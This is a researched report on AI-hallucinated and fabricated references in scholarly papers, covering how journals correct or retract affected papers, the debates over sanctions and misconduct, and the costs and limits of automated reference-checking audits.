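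The papers from both periods should come from the same journals, be of the same types and have equally accessible sources. The judges should not know when a paper appeared. Rewriting every claim in a uniform style, as He and colleagues did, would help hide its date and any sign of AI writing. If the error rate rose, researchers could test whether it rose most in fields where AI use grew fastest. Such a pattern would not prove that AI caused the increase, but it would be much stronger evidence than the increase alone.

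### Whether inaccurate citations are the larger problem

Hosseini objected to the *Lancet* audit, telling Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations of real works are a bigger problem than nonexistent ones, and that "we are far from being able to even detect them".

For the literature as a whole, the evidence supports Hosseini on inaccurate citations. Major quotation errors affect about 8% of quotations in medicine, roughly thirty times the estimated rate of hallucinated references. Baethge and Jergas cite an earlier study in which 21% of incorrect quotations were highly important to the paper's message and only 5% were negligible. But these errors predate AI, so they aren't evidence that AI causes more inaccurate citations than invented ones.

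Several tests of AI drafts point in that direction. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, GPT invented 12 studies while drafting updates to a lymphoma guideline, and took the wrong data from real studies 15 times. Both GPT and Gemini also exaggerated evidence, for example by calling modest effects "practice-changing". Jung and colleagues cite a test of manuscripts written by ChatGPT in which 60.4% of the references were accurate but only 22.2% of the citations in the text were highly relevant. The reviewers in *Peer-reviewed by human experts* found miscitations and unreferenced statements throughout a literature review written by AI. All of these drafts were unedited, and nobody knows how many such errors authors correct before they publish.

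Hosseini would be right even if only a small number remained. If AI had raised the rate of major errors from 8.0% to 8.3%, it would have added more unsupported claims to biomedical papers than hallucinated references. Detecting a rise that small would require checking about 130,000 quotations from each period. Hosseini's view is therefore plausible, but a hand-checked study of any realistic size could not confirm or refute it.

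The remark about detection is too pessimistic for sources unrelated to the claim, which current models usually recognize when they have the right passage. It is fair for sources that only partly support the claim, and even more so for biased or incomplete citation. An author can represent every cited source accurately and still leave out the studies that found the opposite. To detect that, a checker would have to search the literature for the missing studies, and none of these systems does.

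## What publishers do once a paper is flagged

An outsider who confirms that a reference is fabricated can report it, but only the journal or its publisher can correct or retract the paper. They usually ask the authors for an explanation, assess the reply, and publish a notice if they find a real problem. Many journals look to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) for guidance on these steps, but that guidance leaves a lot of room for judgment, and publishers have treated similar errors very differently.

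### From a report to a notice

Reports often come from people who only wanted to read a source. A colleague asked Jessica Waite, a librarian at an English hospital, to find two papers cited in an article about mental health after bowel surgery. Waite looked in the journal issues where they should have been and found different articles. Retraction Watch reported in March 2026 that 12 of the article's 14 references did not exist.

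The journal or publisher then questions the authors. In May 2026, the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references were faulty, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the authors for details to verify the references, decided that the replies did not resolve its concerns, and retracted the editorial on November 12.

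Publishers may treat a paper more leniently if its authors can explain the errors. An earlier report that appears with Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) describes a paper in *Environment and Planning E*, a Sage journal. The journal's inquiry found that the authors had submitted the manuscript with correct references. One of them then used ChatGPT instead of reference software to insert the citations, without the submitting author's knowledge. The editor concluded that none of the references were made up and recommended "corrective actions" to Sage. Chris Graf of Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that his company corrects a paper if the authors can document how the error arose and show that the rest is reliable. But he said such references more often reflect broader problems with the content.

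The editor makes the final decision. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) give publishers a supporting role, partly to limit the influence of business interests, but make an exception when the editor has a conflict of interest. The exception matters because editors sometimes write the papers in question. The journal's own editors co-wrote the withdrawn editorial. In another case, the editor-in-chief of a pharmacy journal was the last author of a paper in which five of 17 references did not appear to exist.

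Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarizes the criteria for each type of notice. A correction is for a small error that does not affect the conclusions or involve misconduct. A retraction requires clear evidence of a more serious problem, such as unreliable findings, misrepresentation, misconduct, or serious doubt about who is accountable for the research. An expression of concern warns readers about a credible problem while the evidence is inconclusive. The journal may then issue a correction, retract the paper or make no change, and it can leave the expression of concern up permanently if it cannot resolve the matter.

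None of the criteria in this summary mentions fabricated references, so editors have to decide which one applies. COPE counts undisclosed use of AI as misrepresentation, which is a ground for retraction. If a chatbot produced one false reference in an introduction and the authors did not disclose this, one editor could retract the paper while another treated the reference as a small error, and both would be following the guidance. COPE discussed irrelevant, mismatched and fabricated references at a forum in June 2026, according to AcademicJobs' *Understanding the COPE Forum and Its Focus on Citation Practices*.

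### How long it takes

COPE advises editors to retract a paper as soon as they are convinced that it is seriously flawed. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* lists circumstances that should not delay a retraction, including uncooperative authors and an unfinished investigation by their university. If the decision is likely to take several months, the journal should publish an expression of concern in the meantime.

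The guidelines set no deadline. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said the time needed varies too widely. Andrew Grey, a researcher in Auckland whose reports have led to many retractions, called this too vague. He thinks a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision, and says it can currently take many months.

The US National Academies proposed firmer time limits in a report published on November 24, 2026. The report says editors should finish most reviews within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months, at least when the concerns involve a single paper (文, 2026, *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*). It also recommends that journals look for errors themselves, for example by auditing all their papers or monitoring websites where readers report problems.

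Nobody knows how far journals are from meeting these limits, because they rarely disclose when they first heard of a problem. The best available figure is the time from publication to retraction, about 2.4 years, but this includes the time before anyone noticed the error. In one case that did not involve AI, *Scientific Reports* published a paper in 2021 claiming that an exploding asteroid had destroyed an ancient city near the Dead Sea. The journal published a critique of the data analysis in 2022 but did not retract the paper until April 2025, according to Hayadan, an Israeli science news site.

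In documented cases, publishers took from days to most of a year to respond to fabricated references. Springer Nature publicly flagged the pharmacy paper within about nine days of publication, and decided to retract a machine-learning book two weeks after Retraction Watch reported its false references. The *British Educational Research Journal* took nine months to retract a paper with 21 fake references, one of 19 articles it withdrew, according to *BERA's delusional, self-serving retraction statement* by Vainker, a critic of the journal. Press coverage may have sped up the faster responses, but there are too few cases to be sure.

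### The 2,810 papers in the *Lancet* audit

Topaz's team found fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Columbia Nursing reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of these papers by the time of the audit in February 2026, which means they had acted on about 45.

Much of this figure may reflect how recent the papers were, though it has been read as a sign that publishers ignore the problem. If the archive grew at a steady rate, about three quarters of the affected papers had appeared since January 2025, so they were less than 14 months old. Papers that are eventually retracted usually stay in the literature longer than that. Many of the errors had probably never been reported, since the team did not publish its findings until May. The 98.4% is better evidence that nobody had noticed the false references than that publishers had refused to act.

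A second count, made several months after the letter appeared, would be a fairer test of the publishers, but nobody seems to have published one. Such a count is difficult partly because retraction databases have no separate category for fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues have asked for that category, and want publishers to screen their back catalogs and correct or retract papers whose conclusions are compromised. The publications that *Nature* identified could provide another test, because all five publishers in that sample said they would investigate those publications.

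### Three retractions and a correction

The cases below all involve references that an AI tool invented or corrupted. The details of the three retractions come from 李 and 梅, who draw on the journals' notices and press reports. The details of the correction come from Naddaf and Quill.

| Paper | Published | Outcome | Problem with the references | Other reported problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PNAS* commentary on the aging brain | September 29, 2025 | Retracted July 6, 2026 | Most of a dozen or so match nothing in public databases | AI-generated figure, against the journal's policy |
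| Study of Hong Kong fertility, *China Population and Development Studies* | October 2025 | Retracted December 15, 2025 | AI invented some of them | None |
| *Journal of Medical Ethics* paper on biased algorithms | September 2025 | Retracted May 28, 2026 | Author used AI to find sources and did not check them | Evidence of manipulated peer review |
| *International Dental Journal* paper on ChatGPT and carbon emissions | By January 2026 | Corrected March 2026 | One corrupted reference to a real preprint | None |

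The dental case was the simplest. In January, Guillaume Cabanac reported that the paper's reference to his preprint was garbled, and two months later the journal replaced it with the right one. Brett Duane, a co-author, said that a suggestion from ChatGPT had been added by accident during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. He also said the authors had independently verified the references ChatGPT suggested, but they evidently missed this error.

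The *PNAS* authors could have offered a similar repair. They had started with the PubMed IDs of real papers, so they should have been able to replace the references that Copilot invented. But most of their reference list was wrong, and the AI-generated figure broke a separate rule. The notice mentions both problems, so it is hard to tell whether the journal would have retracted the commentary for its references alone.

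The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retraction is even weaker evidence of how journals treat false references, because the notice also cites evidence of manipulated peer review, which COPE treats as a ground for retraction in its own right. The journal declined to give details. The paper's sole author, a US high-school student, acknowledged using AI to find and understand sources.

Only the Hong Kong retraction seems to have been based solely on the references, and the corresponding author requested it. That request may explain why the retraction took just two months, since the journal didn't have to persuade reluctant authors. The four cases fit a general pattern in which journals correct a paper when the error is isolated and convincingly explained, and retract it when the errors are numerous or accompanied by other problems. They do not show that a journal would retract an otherwise sound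 paper over one false reference if its authors objected.

### Whether every fabricated reference should lead to retraction

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, the former editors who wrote the commentary on the *Lancet* letter, favor retraction. They argue that authors take responsibility for a whole paper, and that retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully.

The second reason conflicts with COPE's guidance, which says that retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors. That reason also depends on authors fearing retraction. The National Academies committee wants to reduce that fear because it discourages researchers from reporting their own honest mistakes. One of its members, Dorothy Bishop, told *Nature* that authors should not associate retraction with the stigma of misconduct. If the committee succeeds, retraction will be less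 of a deterrent to careless authors.

A better argument for a strict rule is that a fabricated citation undermines trust. One commenter on Retraction Watch, a frequent peer reviewer, argues that it proves the authors neither read the cited work nor wrote the paper. They cannot have read an article that does not exist, but software can corrupt a reference to an article they did read, as happened at *Environment and Planning E*, or add a false one to a text they wrote themselves, as happened to Topaz.

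Another commenter asks whether journals should also retract every paper that misrepresents a real source. Major quotation errors are so common in medicine that this would mean retracting most of the medical literature. A misrepresented source may mislead readers as badly as a nonexistent one, though a defender of the strict rule could answer that misreading a source is the less serious error.

The strict rule would also require a very large number of retractions. Naddaf and Quill estimate 110,000 affected publications in 2025, while the Retraction Watch Database contains over 65,000 retractions in total, according to a roundup shown with Retraction Watch's *Critics of birdsong study fight to be named in Nature's retraction*. The rule may still be right, but journals would have to work far faster than they do now, and they might apply it only to the papers that somebody happened to report.

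David Resnik and Topaz would choose between retracting and correcting a paper based on the role the fabricated references play in it. Topaz favors retraction when they are central to the paper's conclusions, and correction when one or two are incidental. The main reason is that a retraction is a warning not to rely on a paper's findings. If a clinical trial's introduction cites a nonexistent paper on how common a disease is, deleting the reference doesn't make the trial's results any less sound, so retracting the trial would mislead doctors about the treatment.

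Authors have a strong incentive to call a false reference incidental, and an editor may not be able to tell whether the paper has other faults. Cabanac told Naddaf and Quill that a paper with hallucinated references is "like a plane flying with inexistent bolts". He wants publishers to issue an expression of concern promptly, then decide between correction and retraction. The early notice would protect readers during the investigation without prejudging its outcome.

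Judging a paper by the role of its false references is also hard for editorials and commentaries, which have no results of their own. In the Taylor & Francis case, the authors' failure to explain the errors was decisive. Editors therefore seem to need to ask both whether the conclusions hold without the false references and whether the authors can account for them. An editor could then correct the clinical trial paper if its authors had a documented explanation, and retract it if they had none and the editor could no longer trust the rest.

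### When a false reference is misconduct

Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini would call fabricated references misconduct if they serve as data that directly support a paper's findings. This mainly applies to literature reviews and bibliometric studies, which analyze publications. Suppose a review reports that 15 of 20 trials found a drug effective, but four of the 15 do not exist. Without them, the result is 11 of 16. The invented trials changed the result just as invented patients would in a clinical study, so Resnik and Hosseini regard such references as fabricated data.

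Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct requires intent and that institutions, not journals, should judge it. An author who trusted a chatbot's list of trials did not intend to make any up. Universities can also investigate more thoroughly, because they can question co-authors and ask for drafts and chat logs, while a journal mostly depends on what the authors choose to send.

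The strongest reply is that an author can be at fault without intending to deceive. A Retraction Watch commenter argues that failing to check that one's citations exist "borders on reckless behavior". Whether recklessness counts as misconduct depends on the institution's definition. A researcher who publishes a review without opening any of the trials it counts has a much weaker defense than one who overlooks a false reference in an introduction.

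COPE advises journals not to wait for an institution's verdict on misconduct, so an editor can retract the review because its result is unreliable and leave the question of misconduct to the university. Hosseini says a journal must publish a correction even if the false reference did not affect the findings and the authors disclosed their use of AI.

### Sanctions on authors

Journals and conferences mostly penalize the manuscript. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references, and ICLR rejected such submissions. Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision instead if the errors neither affect the conclusions nor suggest wider misconduct. At the *Review of International Political Economy*, Alison Johnston also bars authors from resubmitting a manuscript rejected for this reason, but they can still send it to another journal.

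A ban on the author is harder to avoid. Retraction Watch carried the headline "arXiv to ban researchers with hallucinated references" in one of its weekly lists of links. For researchers in physics or computer science, who routinely post their papers on arXiv, losing access could be a heavier penalty than one rejection. If the ban applied to every co-author, it could also punish people who did nothing wrong. At *Environment and Planning E*, the submitting author did not know that a colleague had used ChatGPT on the references.

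Institutions can impose the most serious penalties. According to 李 and 梅, the University of Hong Kong told the media that the Hong Kong paper's corresponding author had given up the post of associate dean and related research duties. The university also said that the paper's first author, a doctoral student, would go through its disciplinary procedures.

ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, part of the rules of an international committee of medical journal editors, states that after a finding of fraud, editors cannot assume the author's earlier work is valid. They may retract that work, publish an expression of concern, or ask the author's institution to vouch for it. The rule is meant for fraud, so the decision to call a false reference fraud or an honest error can determine what happens to the author's earlier papers.

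Some penalties are informal. A peer reviewer who commented on Retraction Watch keeps private blacklists of authors and journals. The reviewer also mentions proposals to bar such authors from submitting to a venue for five years. An author can appeal a journal's decision, but may never learn that they are on a reviewer's blacklist.

### The risk of a wrong accusation

Reference checkers often flag correct references, and even a real error may have an innocent cause. In *Broken citation or academic misconduct?*, Jeremiah (2026) points out that reference managers can import wrong details from web pages. One of them, Mendeley, had a fault that showed the same references in different browser tabs. Jeremiah advises looking for the work on the publisher's site and in a trusted index, comparing the details, and reading the relevant passage before accusing anyone.

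The National Academies' report on retractions shows how easily people can confuse these errors. The Academies postponed its release after the journal *Science* found references that looked fabricated, according to Hayadan. The Academies explained in *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) that the cited works were real and relevant, but some of the authors' first names were wrong. They checked every citation and published the report five days late. They also ran an AI detector on the text, which flagged nothing, but this does not show where the wrong names came from.

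An accusation can lead to a formal investigation even if the case is later dismissed. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (September 2026) reported that Sweden's national misconduct committee had dismissed a case against a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, whose book allegedly contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use.

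Accusers also take a risk. In November 2025, Retraction Watch reported that a computing society had withdrawn works for "citation falsification", months after a sleuth was convicted of defamation. People who report a reference can reduce the risk to themselves and to the authors by stating only what they have established. An editor can check the claim "I could not find this article in the journal's archive" in minutes, but an outsider rarely has the evidence to support "The authors used ChatGPT to invent this article".

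False references can also harm the people they name, because readers may believe those people wrote something they did not. The people named often have no reason to look at the paper that cites them. Sarah Richardson, an academic, learned of a hallucinated citation involving her work when the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed her on March 31, 2026. Few editors seem to take this step, judging by the headline of Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

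## What an audit costs and which step limits it

The cost of an audit depends mostly on how many possible errors people have to check. Software can now find one for a few cents, but a person then needs minutes or hours to decide whether it is real, and a publisher's inquiry can last for months.

### The machine check

Looking up references is the quickest kind of check. Sakai and colleagues timed their free tool, HalluCiteChecker, on 100 long papers from ACL 2025. It checked them all in about 12 minutes and took at most 35 seconds on any one paper. On a MacBook Air it took about 15 seconds per paper. At that speed, 40 laptops could check seven million papers, roughly a year's output, in a month. The audit would be poor, however, because the tool compares only titles and mainly covers computer science.

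Having a language model read the whole paper costs more. In early 2025, the Black Spatula Project paid between 15 cents and several dollars per paper, depending on the paper's length and the sequence of prompts, according to heise online. Bianchi and colleagues put the cost of their GPT-5 checker at less than $0.50 per paper, so scanning their 2,500 papers cost at most $1,250. At that rate, checking seven million papers would cost at most $3.5 million. Zimmer (2026) puts the world's output higher, at more than 10 million studies and other publications a year, which would cost about $5 million to check. Neither total includes the cost of obtaining the papers.

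### Thirty-three million flags

The GPT-5 checker raised an average of 4.66 flags per paper. If papers in every field drew as many flags as the machine-learning papers in that audit, seven million papers would produce about 33 million. If a person needs 15 minutes to find the passage, redo the step and decide whether the flag is correct, checking them all would take about 8.2 million hours, or a year's work for some 4,800 people at 1,700 hours each. At an assumed $50 an hour, this would cost about $410 million, more than 100 times as much as the scan. The human work would cost as little as the scan only if a person could settle each flag in eight seconds.

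The 15 minutes is a guess. Comparing two numbers in the same paper may take one minute, while finding a counterexample to a theorem may take an afternoon. The estimate also allows for only one reader per flag. *Set-up, validation, evaluation, and cost-benefit analysis of an AI-assisted assessment*, a study of automated screening, describes the usual process as two reviewers plus a third to settle disagreements. In *GhostCite*, independent reviewers also double-checked every flagged citation.

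The table shows how the total changes with the assumptions. Except in the second row, it covers seven million papers.

| Assumption | Flags to read | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, 15 minutes per flag | 33 million | 8.2 million |
| The same, for 10 million papers | 47 million | 11.7 million |
| Two readers per flag | 33 million | 16.3 million |
| No false positives | 27 million | 6.8 million |
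| Only flags marked as substantive | 2.9 million | 0.7 million |
| Only those flags, at one hour each | 2.9 million | 2.9 million |

Removing every false positive would cut people's work by only about 17%, because about 83% of the checker's flags were right when people examined them. A better checker would also find more of the real mistakes, since this one missed 40% of the errors planted to test it. A perfect checker would leave people with 45 million real mistakes to read, which is more work than the current checker gives them.

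Reading only the flags marked substantive saves much more. The checker marked at least one mistake as substantive in about 27% of the papers, and the table assumes 1.5 such flags in each of these papers, based on the hand-checked sample. But an hour per substantive flag may be more realistic than 15 minutes. A reader who relied on the checker's label would also have missed 28% of the confirmed mistakes that people considered substantive.

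Precision matters far more for references, because nearly all of them are real. Yin and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are fabricated. If that rate held for the seven million papers, and each had 50 references, about 945,000 of the 350 million references would be fabricated. The best two-stage system that Kim and colleagues tested would catch nearly all of these but raise about 13 million false flags. At an assumed five minutes per flag, checking all the flags would take people almost 1.2 million hours. Cutting the false-positive rate by 90% would reduce this to about 190,000 hours.

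Kim and colleagues conclude that the false-positive rate, more than recall, limits where editors can use these checkers. The rate ranged from 4.3% to 70.2% across the thirteen tools in their main comparison. At those rates, checking 350 million references would produce between 15 million and 245 million false flags. The tool with the lowest rate checked only DOIs and missed most of the false references, so editors cannot choose a tool by its false-positive rate alone.

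The amount of reading also depends on the purpose of the audit. Correcting the literature requires a decision on every flag, but a sample is enough to estimate how common mistakes are. Bianchi and colleagues needed to check only 316 of roughly 11,650 flags for their estimate. At 15 minutes per flag, that is about 79 hours of work instead of 2,900.

Sakai and colleagues audited language-processing conferences to find which papers contained a fabricated reference, so they stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one. This cannot have saved much work, because nine in ten of the flagged papers had no fabricated reference, and the team had to check every flag in those.

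### What expert checkers cost

A program in Switzerland shows the price of a more thorough check. ERROR, which the psychologists Malte Elson and Ruben Arslan launched with colleagues in February 2024, pays specialists to look for errors in important published papers, starting in psychology. It copies the bug bounties that software companies pay to people who find security flaws. Reviewers receive up to 1,000 Swiss francs (about $1,100) per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are, according to an article by Elson that Slashdot quotes. Authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones. (Horizons' *PEER REVIEW* (2024) gives the reward for finding a mistake as 250 to 2,000 francs.)

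The University of Bern's project page, *ERROR*, lists a budget of 250,000 francs for the four years to January 2028. At the full rates, a paper without errors costs 1,500 francs and a paper with a very serious error costs 3,750. Even if the whole budget went on these payments, it would cover only about 170 papers without errors or 67 with very serious ones.

ERROR's reviewers can examine a study's materials, data and code, so they can find errors that a scan of the text would miss. But checking seven million papers this way would cost more than 10 billion francs. One of the project's aims is to estimate whether error detection is worth the cost.

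Even with enough money, it may be hard to find enough experts. In early 2025, the founder of the Black Spatula Project considered them the main bottleneck, and journals compete for the same people. Silverchair (2026), whose ScholarOne system handles submissions for many journals, reports that editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to obtain one review, up from 2.3 in 2018. The pool of reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025, but submissions rose by 33% in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

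### The publisher's investigation

*Nature* estimated that 110,000 publications from 2025 contain invalid references. If a publisher's inquiry into a confirmed error takes five hours of staff time, which is again an assumption, inquiries into all these publications would take 550,000 hours, or a year's work for about 320 full-time employees.

Most published cost figures are for misconduct investigations, which go much further than an audit. Michalek, Hutson and colleagues (2010), in *The Costs and Underappreciated Consequences of Research Misconduct*, estimated the direct costs of one case at nearly $525,000. That was more than the direct cost of the research, according to Retraction Watch's *How much money does scientific fraud waste?* (2014). *Research misconduct oversight* examined 17 US cases from 2000 to 2005 and found that each cost between $116,160 and $2,192,620. Roswell Park, the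 cancer center where Michalek worked, estimated the national total at more than $110 million a year, which equals about 210 cases at $525,000 each.

These figures are old and concern suspected fraud, whereas an editor may be able to settle a garbled reference with a few emails. But a large audit would also uncover some suspected fraud. If one in a thousand of the 2.9 million substantive flags led to a misconduct case, and each case cost only as much as the cheapest of the 17, the total would be about $330 million, which is most of what it would cost to read all 33 million flags.

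Editors may also have too little time for these inquiries. Ross (2026), in *Who is to blame for a journal's recent glut of retractions?*, describes 161 recent retractions at the Elsevier journal Stoten, many of them over conflicts of interest and authors added late in review. Ross asks whether editors who handle hundreds of papers a year can be expected to notice such problems, or whether publishers need better systems. The same editors would also have to deal with false references, which are a separate problem.

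### A quarter of a million flagged cancer papers

Software can quickly flag more papers than publishers can investigate, as a study in *The BMJ* shows. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognize papers that resemble the output of paper mills. Their examples were the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database links to paper mills. For comparison, they used an equal number of papers that were probably genuine, mostly from leading journals or from countries with few or no such retractions.

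They then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024, and it flagged 261,245 (9.87%). Journals had retracted 2,270 cancer papers with a paper-mill label, less than 1% of the number flagged.

Many of the flags must be wrong. Scancar and colleagues calculate that if paper mills produced 10% of cancer papers, about 30% of the flags, or roughly 78,000 papers, would be false positives. This estimate uses results from the first test set, where the model wrongly flagged 12 of 275 genuine papers (4.4%). On a second, larger set, it wrongly flagged only 27 of 3,100 (0.9%).

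The 30% does not quite fit the number of papers flagged. If 10% of papers came from mills and the model had the error rates of the first test, it should have flagged about 12.6% of the literature, but it flagged 9.87%. At those error rates, 9.87% implies that 6.7% of papers came from mills and 41% of the flags were wrong. At the error rates of the second test, it implies that 10.4% came from mills and only 8% of the flags were wrong. The number of wrongly flagged papers could therefore be between about 20,000 and 110,000, or higher if genuine papers in ordinary journals look more like paper-mill products than the comparison papers do.

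An editor would find these flags much harder to resolve than a flag on a reference. The model flags a paper because its wording resembles that of retracted papers, so the editor has no particular statement to look up. To establish whether the experiments took place, the editor might have to ask for raw data or laboratory records. Scancar and colleagues therefore present each flag as a signal for human judgment and do not accuse anyone of fraud.

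In the largest known clean-up, Wiley took over the publisher Hindawi, then retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers and closed 19 journals in two years. At that rate, one publisher would need more than 47 years to deal with the 261,245 flagged papers. Publishers can work in parallel, but the flagged papers are concentrated among the largest ones. Springer Nature published 40,293 of them, which would take more than seven years at Wiley's pace. Meanwhile, readers would be unable to tell which of the flagged papers were sound.

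### Paywalls, missing records and rate limits

Scancar and colleagues used only titles and abstracts because full texts are often behind paywalls. In *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, Kaurov and Oreskes say that a global audit depends on both computing power and access to full texts. The estimate of $3.5 million assumes that the auditor already has access to every full text.

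Even open-access papers can be incomplete. *Gemini Scientific Peer Reviews*, a public catalog of AI-written reviews of biomedical papers, uses only the main text from the Europe PMC archive. The model can't open supplementary files or outside data repositories, so it may report a detail as missing when the authors provided it there. People can submit the missing context on the site and request adjudication. Relying on authors for part of the checking keeps the project's costs low, but a wrong review can remain online if the paper's authors never hear of it.

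Reference checks have a similar problem because the databases lack some real works, such as books and articles in non-English journals. *GhostCite* acknowledges that it may have misclassified some internal or poorly indexed papers as invalid despite its double check. If 5% of the 350 million references pointed to real works missing from the databases, a checker that flagged every failed search would raise 17.5 million false flags from this cause alone.

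The published error rates probably understate how often genuine references are falsely flagged. Kim and colleagues took the genuine references in their benchmark from well-indexed machine-learning venues, plus a few preprints, and confirmed that each title appeared in at least two databases. A history paper that cites archives and old books would almost certainly produce more false flags.

Databases also limit how many queries they accept. Badalova and Mayr list these limits among the practical problems with the five free checkers they tested. If a database accepted ten queries a second, looking up 350 million references once would take more than a year, and an AI agent that made five look-ups per reference would take more than five years. Kim and colleagues excluded two other checkers from their main comparison because neither returned its own verdicts at the scale of the benchmark, whose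 main set has only 1,119 references.

An auditor can avoid the limits by downloading a database and searching the copy. HalluCiteChecker works this way, which is why it is so fast. But the copy has to be updated and contains no more than the original database. The auditor can also save slower searches for the few references that are still unmatched, as Yin's team did with Google Scholar.

### Authors who run the checkers first

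Authors can use most of the same tools. Abbonato offers CheckIfExist for free and says it returns results within seconds. Bianchi and colleagues recommend running their checker before submitting a paper. According to Scalene (2026), a newsletter on peer review, authors with access to a reviewer's or publisher's tools should use them to test and revise their manuscripts.

A paper improves when its authors respond to a flag by going back to the source, but they can also clear the flag without fixing the problem. Suppose a chatbot has invented a source for the claim that a drug halves the risk of relapse. The checker flags the reference, and the author asks the chatbot for a real paper on the drug and cites that instead. The new reference passes every look-up, even if the cited paper reports no such effect. That mismatch is much harder to find than an invented reference, which software can detect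 in seconds.

Paper mills have the strongest reason to use a checker to correct their own manuscripts. A mill could run a manuscript through the GPT-5 checker ten times, correcting it after each round, for less than $5. The corrected manuscript could still report invented experiments. Scancar and colleagues expect mills to adapt as detection threatens their income. They give three possible explanations for the slight fall in flagged papers after 2022: mills switched to new templates, publishers' countermeasures worked, or PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers.

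Keeping a checker secret makes it harder to evade. Three journals from a major publisher use the model from the *BMJ* study to screen cancer manuscripts, and they don't tell authors when it flags one. People make the final decision, and the journals never reject a manuscript because of the model alone. Secrecy makes sense for a tool that looks for traces of fraud, but it would be wasteful for false references and wrong calculations, since honest authors could correct most of those themselves if they saw the flags.

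### Before or after publication

The strongest economic argument for checking at submission is that authors can do much of the adjudication. At 15 minutes per flag, 4.66 flags take about 70 minutes per paper. Across seven million papers, this is the same 8.2 million hours that would occupy 4,800 full-time checkers, but few authors would notice an extra hour after months of work on a paper. They also have the data and code at hand, and should have the cited sources, so they may need much less than 15 minutes per flag.

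Authors have an interest in dismissing flags, so a journal would still need to verify some of their answers. It would also have to scan more manuscripts than it publishes. If each paper went to three journals, including the one that accepted it, and each journal ran its own scan, the total cost of scanning would rise from $3.5 million to $10.5 million. That is still small compared with the cost of paying people to read the flags. The publisher would normally pay for the scan, though it could pass the cost on through subscriptions or author fees.

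An error raised after publication takes up an outsider's and an editor's time before the authors answer a question they could have answered at submission. By then, readers may already have relied on the paper. Volunteers who report errors are usually unpaid, publishers pay for their own inquiries, and universities bear most of the cost of misconduct cases.

ERROR argues on its page that research funders, publishers and academic societies share responsibility for preventing and detecting errors. Funders have a financial reason to contribute. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* divided the value of each grant from the US National Institutes of Health by the number of papers linked to it. For retracted papers with this funding, nearly all of which involved falsified or fabricated data, the median was about $239,000. Even ERROR's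 most expensive review would cost less than 2% of that.

Published papers still need checking, since it is too late to screen them at submission. But auditors can choose the ones that matter most, and Kaurov and Oreskes point out that much of the literature gets few or no citations. If people read the flags only for the most-cited 1% of a year's seven million papers, they would have about 330,000 to settle. At 15 minutes per flag, the work would take 48 people a year and cost about $4 million, close to the cost of scanning all seven million papers.

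Not everyone who runs an audit will want to pay for that step. Kaurov and Oreskes warn that the first comprehensive audit could come from an anti-science group or a company that wants to undermine trust in research. For $3.5 million, such a group could publish 33 million unchecked flags and leave researchers to find out which ones were wrong.
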